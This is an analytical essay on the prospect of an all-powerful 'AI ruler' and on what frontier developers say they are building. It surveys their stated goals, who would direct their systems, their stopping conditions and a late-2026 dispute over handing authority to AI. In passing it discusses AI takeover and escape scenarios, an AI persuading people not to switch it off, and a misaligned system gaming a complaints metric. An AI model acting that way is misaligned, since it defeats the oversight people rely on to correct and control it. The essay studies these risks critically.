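# Should society avoid creating an all-powerful AI, and what are frontier developers trying to build?

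## What would an all-powerful AI be?

An all-powerful AI would surpass people in nearly every kind of thinking and would also rule them, with nobody able to overrule or remove it. No such system exists. People who expect, fear or would welcome one often call it an "AI god". "AI ruler" is a plainer and safer name, because "god" implies things that hardly anyone in the debate believes. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) warns that even AGI, a more modest goal, does not mean omniscient or omnipotent machines. An AI ruler would be all-powerful only in relation to people, roughly as a farmer is in relation to a herd. It would still need electricity, obey the laws of physics and sometimes be wrong.

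The idea of an all-powerful AI is old, but companies are now working towards part of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a marked rise in the number of open efforts to build AI beyond human level, both at start-ups that exist only for this purpose and at established firms such as Meta and Alibaba. The companies that train the most capable general models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

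### General intelligence, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do. A chess program can beat every grandmaster but can't write a letter. An AGI could write the letter, find a bug in a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, all as well as a competent professional.

Researchers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tries to measure how close AI systems are to it. It gives them the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, covering abilities such as reading, writing and simple mental speed, and combines the results into a score on which 100% means AGI. The paper describes the models of its time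 as far ahead of people at some tasks but short of AGI overall.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several rivals. The paper argues that human cognition is not really general, so matching it would not make a machine general. It criticizes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task", for leaving out physical skills such as locomotion. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. This seems fair as a point about the science of intelligence, but it matters less to the question of who governs, since a machine could outdo people at strategy, engineering and persuasion without being general in any deep sense. AGI does not require consciousness either, and the 2025 survey uses a separate term, Strong AI, for machines with feelings, beliefs and self-awareness.

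Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Amadori and colleagues describe two versions, one that surpasses the brightest individual in every domain and one that surpasses all of humanity combined. Speed alone might bring a machine much of the way there. In a talk that Davey (2016) summarises in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris imagines a machine no cleverer than a team of MIT researchers, but built from circuits that run about a million times faster than brain tissue. In one week it would do a million weeks of their intellectual work, or about 19,000 years (Harris rounds up to 20,000). Research would speed up this much only if thinking were the slow part, and a drug trial, for example, would still have to wait for patients to recover.

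Many people expect superintelligence to arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and Barrat reprints it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still, which would produce an "intelligence explosion". Today, this would mean that a model writes and tests the training code for its successor, the successor finds improvements that the first model missed, and human researchers no longer set the pace.

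Barrat calls this a proof, which is too strong, because a machine that designs better than people do might still fail to improve much on its own design, and the gains might shrink with every round. Even so, *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, November 2026), an essay on the mood among AI workers in San Francisco, reported that many circles there thought the process might be only a few months away.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good for people. If a shop tells an AI to reduce customer complaints, an aligned system would find out what is annoying the customers and fix it, while a misaligned one would remove the complaints form. The two parts of the definition can conflict, because a system that helps a politician rig an election is pursuing its user's aims and harming everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says he more or less founded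 the field, describes the problem in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* as how to "shape the preferences and behavior of a powerful artificial mind" so that it does not kill everyone.

### Ability, authority and permanence

The word "god" combines three properties that can each exist without the others: very great ability, final authority over people, and being impossible to remove.

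An AI can have great ability without having power over people. For example, a system in a guarded building might answer scientists' questions better than any expert could, and do nothing else. The scientists could ignore its advice, and a technician could shut it down at any moment. Existing AI offers a milder example. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) mentions a breakthrough by Anthropic on a "Holy Grail" problem in mathematics, but solving the problem gave no AI authority over anyone.

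An AI can have authority without being very capable. For example, a legislature could give a crude scoring program final authority over visa applications. The program might use only five facts about each applicant and often weigh them badly, but no official could reverse its decisions. The legislature could still easily remove the program by repealing the law at its next session.

A computer worm that copies itself from machine to machine may survive every attempt to delete it, even though it has no authority over people and an average programmer could have written it. Dependence can also make a program permanent. If an electricity company has run its network for thirty years on one ageing scheduling program, and nobody on the staff could keep the power on without it, the company cannot safely turn the program off.

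Turing had already separated ability from control in a 1951 remark quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In this scenario, machines think better than people, but people remain in charge.

An AI ruler, in the strict sense, is a superintelligence that has all three properties. By definition, a system could have great ability without the other two, but in practice great ability might lead to them, and much of the worry about superintelligence is that it would. In Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, Harris doubted that a mind working a million times faster than its makers would "remain content to take direction from us". An off switch would also offer little protection if the machine could persuade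 the technician not to use it.

Alignment concerns what a system aims at, which is separate from how much power it has. A misaligned program may be harmless because it lacks ability, and a perfectly benevolent AI could still have a ruler's power. Solving alignment would therefore satisfy someone who objects to an AI ruler because it might kill everyone, but not someone who objects because nobody could ever vote it out.

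### Bostrom's four types and the singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, sorted advanced AI by how it would act and how far people would direct it. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, sets out the types:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, already superhuman at arithmetic.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A reader of the guide proposed industrial robots as a crude present-day example.
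- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. The same reader proposed automated trading systems and self-driving cars.
- A tool is AI that resembles an instrument more than an agent, as the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it. The guide imagines software that reads scientific papers all day and turns out accurate books about them, without trying to bring anything about.

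A "sovereign" is an AI that acts without waiting for instructions, and it may have very little power. The word is misleading here because it suggests a ruler. The guide points out that an AI with an ordinary office job and no ambition to take over the world would count as a sovereign, as would any human being, if artificial.

The types also differ less than they seem to, because according to the guide each could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle can supply the blueprints for a machine that acts, and a sovereign can answer questions. Yudkowsky raised a stronger objection to the oracle. He argued that a system must decide what to learn and how to reason to answer difficult questions, so it needs goals of some kind even if all it does is answer. If he is right, an attempt to build an oracle might accidentally produce a sovereign. Bostrom's types are therefore better understood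 as ways of keeping control than as levels of ability, and a system designed as a seemingly safe type may still be unsafe.

Bostrom's other term, the singleton, means a single decision-maker at the top level of the world that no rival can defeat. In the wording that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, it can prevent "any threats to its own existence and supremacy" and control the major features of its domain. This definition covers authority and permanence but not intelligence, so a world government or a dictatorship with unbeatable weapons might qualify.

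Superintelligence could lead to a singleton headed by people or by a machine. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will overpower every rival and keep control of the AI. In this case the AI is something like a genie, and its owners are the singleton. Under what they call the "extinction doctrine", people lose control of the AI, which may then become the singleton itself. An "AI god" in the full sense is a superintelligent sovereign that has become a singleton while there are still people for it to rule. It is disputed whether any singleton would form or whether many rival systems would hold each other in check.

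### How people came to speak of an AI god

Good's 1965 paper comes close to describing a godlike machine. Good opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he predicts that people will fear, respect and perhaps even love such machines. In the paper's most famous sentence, he calls the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Quotations tend to drop that proviso, but Barrat restores it. So Good was thinking mainly about ability, and he hoped that people could control the machine by following its own advice.

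By 1998 Good had lost that hope. In a biographical note for an award, written in the third person, he said he suspected that "survival" in his old opening line should now read "extinction", because international competition kept people from stopping the machines from taking over. He added that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers kept by Good's former assistant.

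Harris gave the phrase a much larger audience. "We seem to be in the process of building a God," Harris concluded in a 2015 Edge essay, then asked whether it would, or even could, be a good one. In a TED talk a year later, Harris based the same conclusion on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. These assumptions support a forecast that machines will become very capable, but they do not show that a machine would rule. For that, Harris relied on the further idea that people could hardly understand such a mind, let alone constrain it.

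Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, took the word more literally. He set up a religious organisation called Way of the Future. In its 2015 filing, which the University of Chicago Divinity School quotes, the organisation promised to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Epstein recounts the rest in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that the coming AI would not be a god that makes lightning or causes hurricanes, but asked what else to call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human". The church closed in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, just over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In November 2023 Levandowski announced its return, and a "couple thousand people" were said to be joining.

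The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2017) quotes Levandowski's wish for a "peaceful, serene transition of control of the planet from humans to whatever", which is the part of his message most relevant to government. The article objects that machines have no desires, and that worshipping a toaster does nothing for the toaster. That is a reasonable objection to a church but a weak one to handing over control, because an automated trading system can lose its owners a fortune without wanting anything.

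By late 2026 people inside the industry were using the phrase about their own work. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God" to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it better than everyone dying. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists five possible arrangements for giving control to AI, the last and most complete of which is "God". *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) recounts the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion for what to type into a machine of godlike intelligence and benevolence: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

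A deliberate transfer of this kind is called handover, and critics call its supporters handoverists. During a public quarrel between companies over handover in November 2026, an old Anthropic slide resurfaced with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since denied that the company supports handover. Williams (2026) disputes this denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. The slide is hard to interpret because "ruled by" gives the machine authority, while "in a box", the field's usual phrase for confinement, suggests that people could still contain it.

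If a frontier developer wants to build something godlike, we still need to ask whether it is aiming for an AI that is only extremely capable, or one that also has authority over people that can't be taken back. We also need to ask whether society should let the developer achieve that aim.

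## What do the leading AI companies say they are building?

Most of the leading AI companies say they are trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. None of them says it wants that AI to rule. Several say outright that people must stay in charge, but they disagree about which people, and few say clearly what would make them stop.

Official statements are weak evidence of what a company will do, and some employees speak quite differently in private. The statements still matter because they let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it later does.

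OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the most. Its charter dates from 2018. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote *Governance of superintelligence* in 2023. OpenAI published two more statements in 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, April) and *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June). Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's goal in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set out Microsoft's goal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025.

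Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe themselves on short web pages, Anthropic's under the title *Making AI systems you can rely on*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has added several long essays. The start-up Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever now leads, has put its whole plan on one page. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the best guide is what Musk has said in public, beginning with a discussion that Fortune (2023) reported. Anthony Aguirre, a campaigner against the race to build AGI, collected remarks by Chinese developers, among others, in *Who’s Involved?*

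In the table, a dash means that these statements give no answer, although the company may have given one elsewhere.

| Company | Ability sought | Purpose | Who directs it | What would make the company stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, later superintelligence | Benefits for all humanity, including a "personal AGI" for everyone | Users, within limits that the public sets | Unsolved safety problems, for a period |
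| Google DeepMind | AGI, eventually | Scientific advances and better lives for billions | – | – |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Cures for disease, growth, freedom | People, with a say for society | Coming to believe that safe AI is impossible |
| Meta | Superintelligence | Each person's own goals | Each user | – |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence in particular fields | Medicine, clean energy, AI companions | People, with the AI always subordinate | No definite condition |
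| xAI | AGI | Understanding the universe | – | – |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | Superintelligence | – | – | Safety falling behind ability (implied) |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Exploring "the essence of AGI" | – | – |

### How capable the AI should be

OpenAI defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than many definitions because the systems must do better than people, rather than equal them, and must work largely on their own. But it covers only work with economic value, so an AI that kept accounts, wrote software and drafted contracts better than people do might qualify even if it were bad at friendship.

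In a 2023 OpenAI statement, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

Microsoft's Suleyman defines AGI differently, as AI that can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that far surpasses them. A system that outperformed people at most office work but lacked some other human skill could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Microsoft's.

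Microsoft proposes to build something narrower than Suleyman's own definition of superintelligence. He describes "humanist superintelligence" as systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. His main example is medical diagnosis. In 2025 he reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at best. Such a system could be far better than any doctor but unable to run a country, so it would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense of the word.

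However, Suleyman also wants to offer everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and be productive. People would ask it for help with their taxes, marriage problems and chemistry homework, so it would have to be good at many things. If Microsoft builds it, the company will find it hard to keep its AI restricted to particular fields.

Anthropic uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence" on its page. It promises AI systems that are "reliable, interpretable, and steerable", which means roughly that they work dependably, researchers can understand what goes on inside them, and people can direct them. This description doesn't cover how capable the systems will be. Amodei does describe their capability, writing of "powerful AI" and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz counted the second phrase 12 times in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) and explained it as millions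 of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed.

That would be a superintelligence by most definitions, so Anthropic's different vocabulary isn't evidence of a less ambitious goal. Aguirre noted that Amodei had predicted powerful AI without explicitly saying he wanted to build it. Amodei was clearer later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which describes Anthropic's strategy as reducing risk by "building the technology carefully".

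Google DeepMind says its interest in general AI dates from DeepMind's start in 2010, and it still presents AGI as the eventual result of its work. According to Aguirre, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Google had agreed to the pursuit of general AI as part of buying DeepMind. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has a more ambitious goal and no intermediate products. It describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

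The Chinese developers in Aguirre's collection say they are pursuing AGI, as their American rivals do. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said its goal was to "explore the essence of AGI". Eddie Wu of Alibaba expected that stronger base models, combined with large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward), would bring the company closer to AGI. Zhipu AI saw video-generating software as a path to it. These remarks date from early 2025 or before and concern research more than policy. But they show that Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI too, which matters to anyone who hopes that American companies could settle the question among themselves.

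### What the AI is for

Amodei makes some of the most specific promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring a "renaissance of democracy and freedom". He has a personal reason to hope for cures, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone can check in 2036 whether most major diseases have cures, but a renaissance of democracy would be harder to check because people already disagree about which countries are becoming freer.

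Anthropic's founders gave a more worried account of their purpose in *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023). They expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and they were not confident that it would go well. So besides pursuing the benefits of AI, the company also aims to influence how everyone else builds it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits or customers favour the company for it, and rivals copy the practice to compete.

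OpenAI's goals have become more concrete. Altman and Pachocki say the company aims to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. They want this partly for safety. They argue that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes to solve it quickly.

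An AI that does AI research would also start recursive self-improvement. OpenAI listed the automated researcher as a goal. Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", but he added that it was already starting to happen at Anthropic too. The two companies may therefore differ less in their research than in how they describe it.

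Meta emphasizes AI for individuals. Zuckerberg expects the greatest effect on people's lives to come from giving each person a superintelligence that helps them reach their goals, create things and "be a better friend". He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who want to automate all valuable work centrally, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". OpenAI's leaders, at least, now reject that view. Altman and Pachocki say complete automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should still decide what is worth doing. Meta's "personal superintelligence", OpenAI's "personal AGI" and Microsoft's "AI companion" sound like much the same product, although "superintelligence" implies far more ability than "companion".

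Besides a companion, Suleyman describes AI for medicine and energy. He predicts cheap and abundant renewable power and storage before 2040, with AI playing a big part. Google DeepMind's aims are similar but less specific. It hopes for technology that could "advance science, transform work, serve diverse communities" and improve billions of lives.

Musk hardly mentions human welfare when he describes xAI's purpose. In the 2023 discussion that Fortune covered, he said he wanted "a good AGI" whose overarching purpose was "just trying to understand the universe". By May 2024 the company had added people to its stated purpose, promising on its website to speed up "human scientific discovery", as quoted in DW's *AI Lexicon — X* (2024). When Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026, he said their joint mission was scaling up "to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe",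 as Fortune (2026) reported. The phrase seems to be a flourish about building AI in space, beyond Earth's limits, though taken literally it would make xAI the only company here that wants its machine to have feelings.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. calls building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time", but gives no purpose for it beyond safety.

### Who is to direct it

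Meta gives the simplest answer, that each person directs their own superintelligence towards "what they value in their own lives". This works well unless people want incompatible things. Suppose one user asks for help buying all the rented housing in a town, and the tenants ask for help stopping the purchase. Somebody has to decide what each system may do for its owner, and initially that would be Meta, which trains the model. Zuckerberg's letter doesn't discuss such cases.

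OpenAI says it wants users to have wide freedom within limits set by the public. In 2023 the company's leaders wanted people everywhere to decide these limits, and the default behaviour of AI systems, democratically, but OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. Three years later Altman repeated that AI companies alone should not make the key decisions, again without naming a process. He argued that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, and he thought the second much better.

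Dean Ball, who writes for OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, goes further, although these are his own views, not the company's. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, August 2026), he argues that human institutions should "retain primacy in the direction of world affairs". He also explains why promising this might not be enough, because people could lose control of society without any AI disobeying an order. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has given ordinary people some power over them. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, a state could ignore its citizens even if they still vote.

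Microsoft rejects an AI ruler more plainly than most AI companies do. Suleyman wants a "subordinate, controllable AI" that keeps humanity "at the top of the food chain". Particular people would have to instruct the AI on humanity's behalf, and he does not say who they would be. He also asks how certain anyone can be of keeping control as superintelligence approaches, and "who makes that assessment?", but he answers neither question.

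Anthropic is clearer about who controls the company than about who would control its AI. It is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Its stockholders and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect the board, which can dismiss Amodei. These rules don't establish who would give orders to a country of geniuses. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he wants democracies to reach powerful AI before authoritarian states do.

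Google DeepMind says in *Finding humour in AI* that it works "in service of society's needs and expectations", which leaves open how society would make its expectations known. Safe Superintelligence does not address that question on its page. This is striking because its leader, Sutskever, put his name to OpenAI's 2023 demand for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems.

### What would make a company stop

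OpenAI's charter contains the most famous stopping rule in the industry. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. The rule is meant to avoid a reckless race. It would never halt the development of AGI, because it applies only when somebody else is about to build it. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether a rival's values were good enough, so it could easily avoid the commitment.

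OpenAI's later statements discuss slowing down rather than standing aside. In 2023 its leaders said stopping superintelligence would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. In November 2025 the company said nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust ways to align and control it, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. That rule covers only deployment, so a company could follow it while training such a system and using it internally.

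By April 2026 Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious problems before proceeding. In June Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow development when necessary. Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, when they proposed shared limits on superintelligence and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

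Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the same sentence he calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two positions are consistent, but whether Anthropic would stop depends entirely on what its leaders believe, and he doesn't say there what evidence would change their minds. The commitment protects the public only as well as those leaders' judgement does, and they have spent years and a great deal of money on the belief that AI can be built safely.

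Slowing down has wider support than stopping. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Agreeing in principle commits them to little, however, and Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. intends to make its systems more capable "as fast as possible", provided that safety stays ahead. The company would presumably have to wait if safety fell behind, but safety and capability have no common scale. A tester might find that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and has become twice as good at chemistry, but those two numbers wouldn't show whether safety or capability was ahead.

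Microsoft's Suleyman writes that a technology is a failure if it doesn't advance human civilisation, and that "we should reject it". He also says that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than them. He sees this as a reason to build more limited systems, which he thinks will be easier to contain.

The only restraint Meta states is that it will be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it lets anyone download and modify. That affects who can get hold of a superintelligence but not whether Meta builds one. Google DeepMind's page and the remarks from xAI and DeepSeek include no condition for stopping. This doesn't prove that these companies would never stop, because several developers also publish separate safety frameworks that set conditions for releasing particular models. But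 those conditions are a much smaller commitment than a condition for giving up the goal would be.

### How the wording has changed

Some companies now say they are building "superintelligence" rather than "AGI", and some now talk less about benefiting humanity and more about keeping people in control.

Meta shows the first change most clearly. Its earlier aim, as Aguirre quotes it, was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available". In July 2025 Meta changed its aim to personal superintelligence and warned about open source instead of promising it. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less of its work. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) noted that Microsoft adopted the word "superintelligence" that November, after renegotiating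 its deal with OpenAI.

OpenAI has been less consistent in its wording. The term "AGI" appears 12 times in the charter but only twice in *Our principles*, where Altman says OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". Two months later, Altman and Pachocki promised a personal AGI for everybody and didn't use the word "superintelligence" at all. By the end of November, superintelligence was the main subject again. The choice of word seems to depend a good deal on the audience and the occasion, so a change in wording doesn't always mean a new plan.

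The US government has made "superintelligence" even harder to interpret. In September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order rebranding AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Under that usage, a program that sorts an agency's mail might count as Super Intelligence. Companies also define the word differently, so two that announce a superintelligence could be announcing machines with almost nothing in common. Meta uses it to mean a very capable assistant, Microsoft uses it to mean an expert system in one field, and OpenAI used it in 2023 to mean something with the output of a giant corporation.

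The shift towards human control matters more to the question of an AI ruler. OpenAI's first mission statement, from 2016, was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The programmer Simon Willison found it in the company's tax filings, which also record each later edit. From 2018 the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Aguirre later noticed a version in which OpenAI's task was to "build" a safe and beneficial AGI, which would mean that OpenAI could not succeed by helping someone else build it. Both 2026 statements return to "ensure" and add much about individual agency, human judgement and human control. The November statement is titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

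"Benefit" and "control" are very different promises. Suppose that an AI took over every government and then cured disease, ended poverty and kept the peace. It would arguably benefit all of humanity, and a company could have built it without departing from the older kind of mission statement. The newer kind forbids it, because people who can't overrule an AI are not in control of it. (OpenAI's charter did already oppose uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which might have covered the case.)

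Not every company has made this change. DeepMind's mission used to be "to solve intelligence, to advance science and benefit humanity", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Welcome to DeepMind*. Now it is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The new version is more modest and cautious, but the aim is still to benefit humanity. Anthropic's legal purpose is similar. It is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Neither statement rules out an AI ruler that treats people well, whatever the two companies actually want.

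### Goals too vague to test

A few of the companies' aims are specific enough to be proved wrong. Amodei's hope will have proved too optimistic if most major diseases still lack cures in 2036, and so will Suleyman's if clean energy isn't cheap by 2040. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for automated research is harder to test, because Altman and Pachocki write only that AI "may" do "a significant fraction" of the work, which could mean a tenth or nine tenths.

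The companies' central goals are vague. AI could "benefit all of humanity" on average while ruining a large minority, or it could benefit everyone slightly and its owners enormously, and it is unclear from the mission statements which of these would count as success. xAI's goal of understanding the universe and DeepSeek's goal of exploring the essence of AGI have no clear point of completion. Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, but its page never defines "safe".

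Companies could make human control easier to test than human benefit. A company could name the people who may switch a system off or change its instructions, say how quickly they must be able to do so, and let outsiders test this. It could also commit in advance to withdrawing any system that failed. None of the mission statements is this specific, and Altman can imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

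## Do the companies intend AI to govern people?

The public evidence does not show that any frontier developer plans to put an AI in charge of society. However, many people in the industry expect AI to end up in charge, and some of them would accept or even want this.

These attitudes are easy to confuse. Suppose a farmer has no children who want the family farm. She may expect a large company to own it one day. If she decides not to fight this, she accepts it. If she thinks the company would look after the land better than anyone else, she prefers it. If she calls the company to arrange a sale, she is planning it. Much of the quarrel over handover in November 2026 was about which of these words described Anthropic.

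### The view inside Anthropic

The quarrel reached a wide audience on 25 November, when Axios published *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), which described a "common view" inside Anthropic. According to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, rather than fight to keep it. They think that once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases demonstrably better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer.

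The word "will" expresses an expectation and "should" a preference, so the report is evidence of both. But it is hard to tell how many people hold the view, because a group of any size can have a consensus and Mills gives no number.

It is also unclear how much power these employees want to transfer. The report uses the phrase "some decision-making power", which is far less than final authority over human affairs, but its headline refers to free will, which sounds like far more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the framing uncharitable. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that people already leave some decisions to AI, and that his own session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was making decisions as he wrote. The report therefore supports the claim that some Anthropic employees would prefer to transfer a good deal of authority. It doesn't establish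 that they want an irreversible transfer, or that the company has adopted their view.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. The training is better evidence than Amodei's remarks because outsiders can test how Claude behaves. But someone who hoped to hand power to a trustworthy AI in ten years would also want today's less trustworthy models to obey, so the training doesn't prove that Anthropic wants humans to stay in control in the long run.

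### The "god in a box" slide

The old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box" looks like the most direct evidence of a plan, but accounts of it differ. Mills describes it as a "product vision slide" from several years ago that came to light during litigation and presented this utopia as Anthropic's "vision for a better world". Mowshowitz seems to describe the same slide, but says it came from a 2023 presentation about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures required for more capable models.

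Both accounts fit a date of 2023. They differ on whether the slide presented a product vision or safety rules, and so on whether it described something the company hoped to build or to prevent, though one presentation could have covered both. Mills names no author. Mowshowitz says the words weren't Amodei's and doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. His doubt about approval is a guess, but a plausible one, since few communications departments would approve the phrase.

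The slide has no identified author or sign of approval, so it shows little more than that someone at Anthropic once thought the phrase suitable for a presentation, perhaps as a joke. If the phrase had been company policy, later documents should contain the same idea in more careful words, but Anthropic's published statements of purpose don't.

### What Amodei has said about giving AI control

Amodei's writing is better evidence because nobody disputes who wrote it. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" describes one possible future economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He adds that the distribution could be "derived from human values".

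Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, through taxes, pensions and benefits. If people's incomes depended on what machines chose to reward, the machines would have authority over them even if they still voted. This passage comes closer to describing an AI ruler than anything else Mills quotes from Amodei. But Amodei was describing a possibility, and the quoted words leave open whether people could change the rules. If a parliament could overrule the AI and replace it, the AI would be more like an extremely powerful civil servant. The passage suggests that Amodei could accept such an economy, but doesn't show that he prefers one.

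Mills collected several other remarks, most of them about particular fields:

- In February 2026 Amodei told the *New York Times* that where lives or safety are at stake "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that society would need time to adapt.
- That month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In November 2024 he expected AI systems to lead research groups, with the AI giving orders to the human scientists.

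He has also said that there will be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where people make worse decisions than an AI would. Unlike some others, then, he does not think that better decisions are enough to justify a handover. His remarks show that he prefers to let AI decide in some fields and expects it to take the lead in research. The comment on weapons is the most troubling, because a government that can use force without soldiers depends less on people's consent. But he presented such weapons as a defence against other states, and said nothing there about using them to rule.

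### The denial, and the line between governing and doing tasks

The day the Axios report appeared, Amodei responded in a long post on X. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its story.

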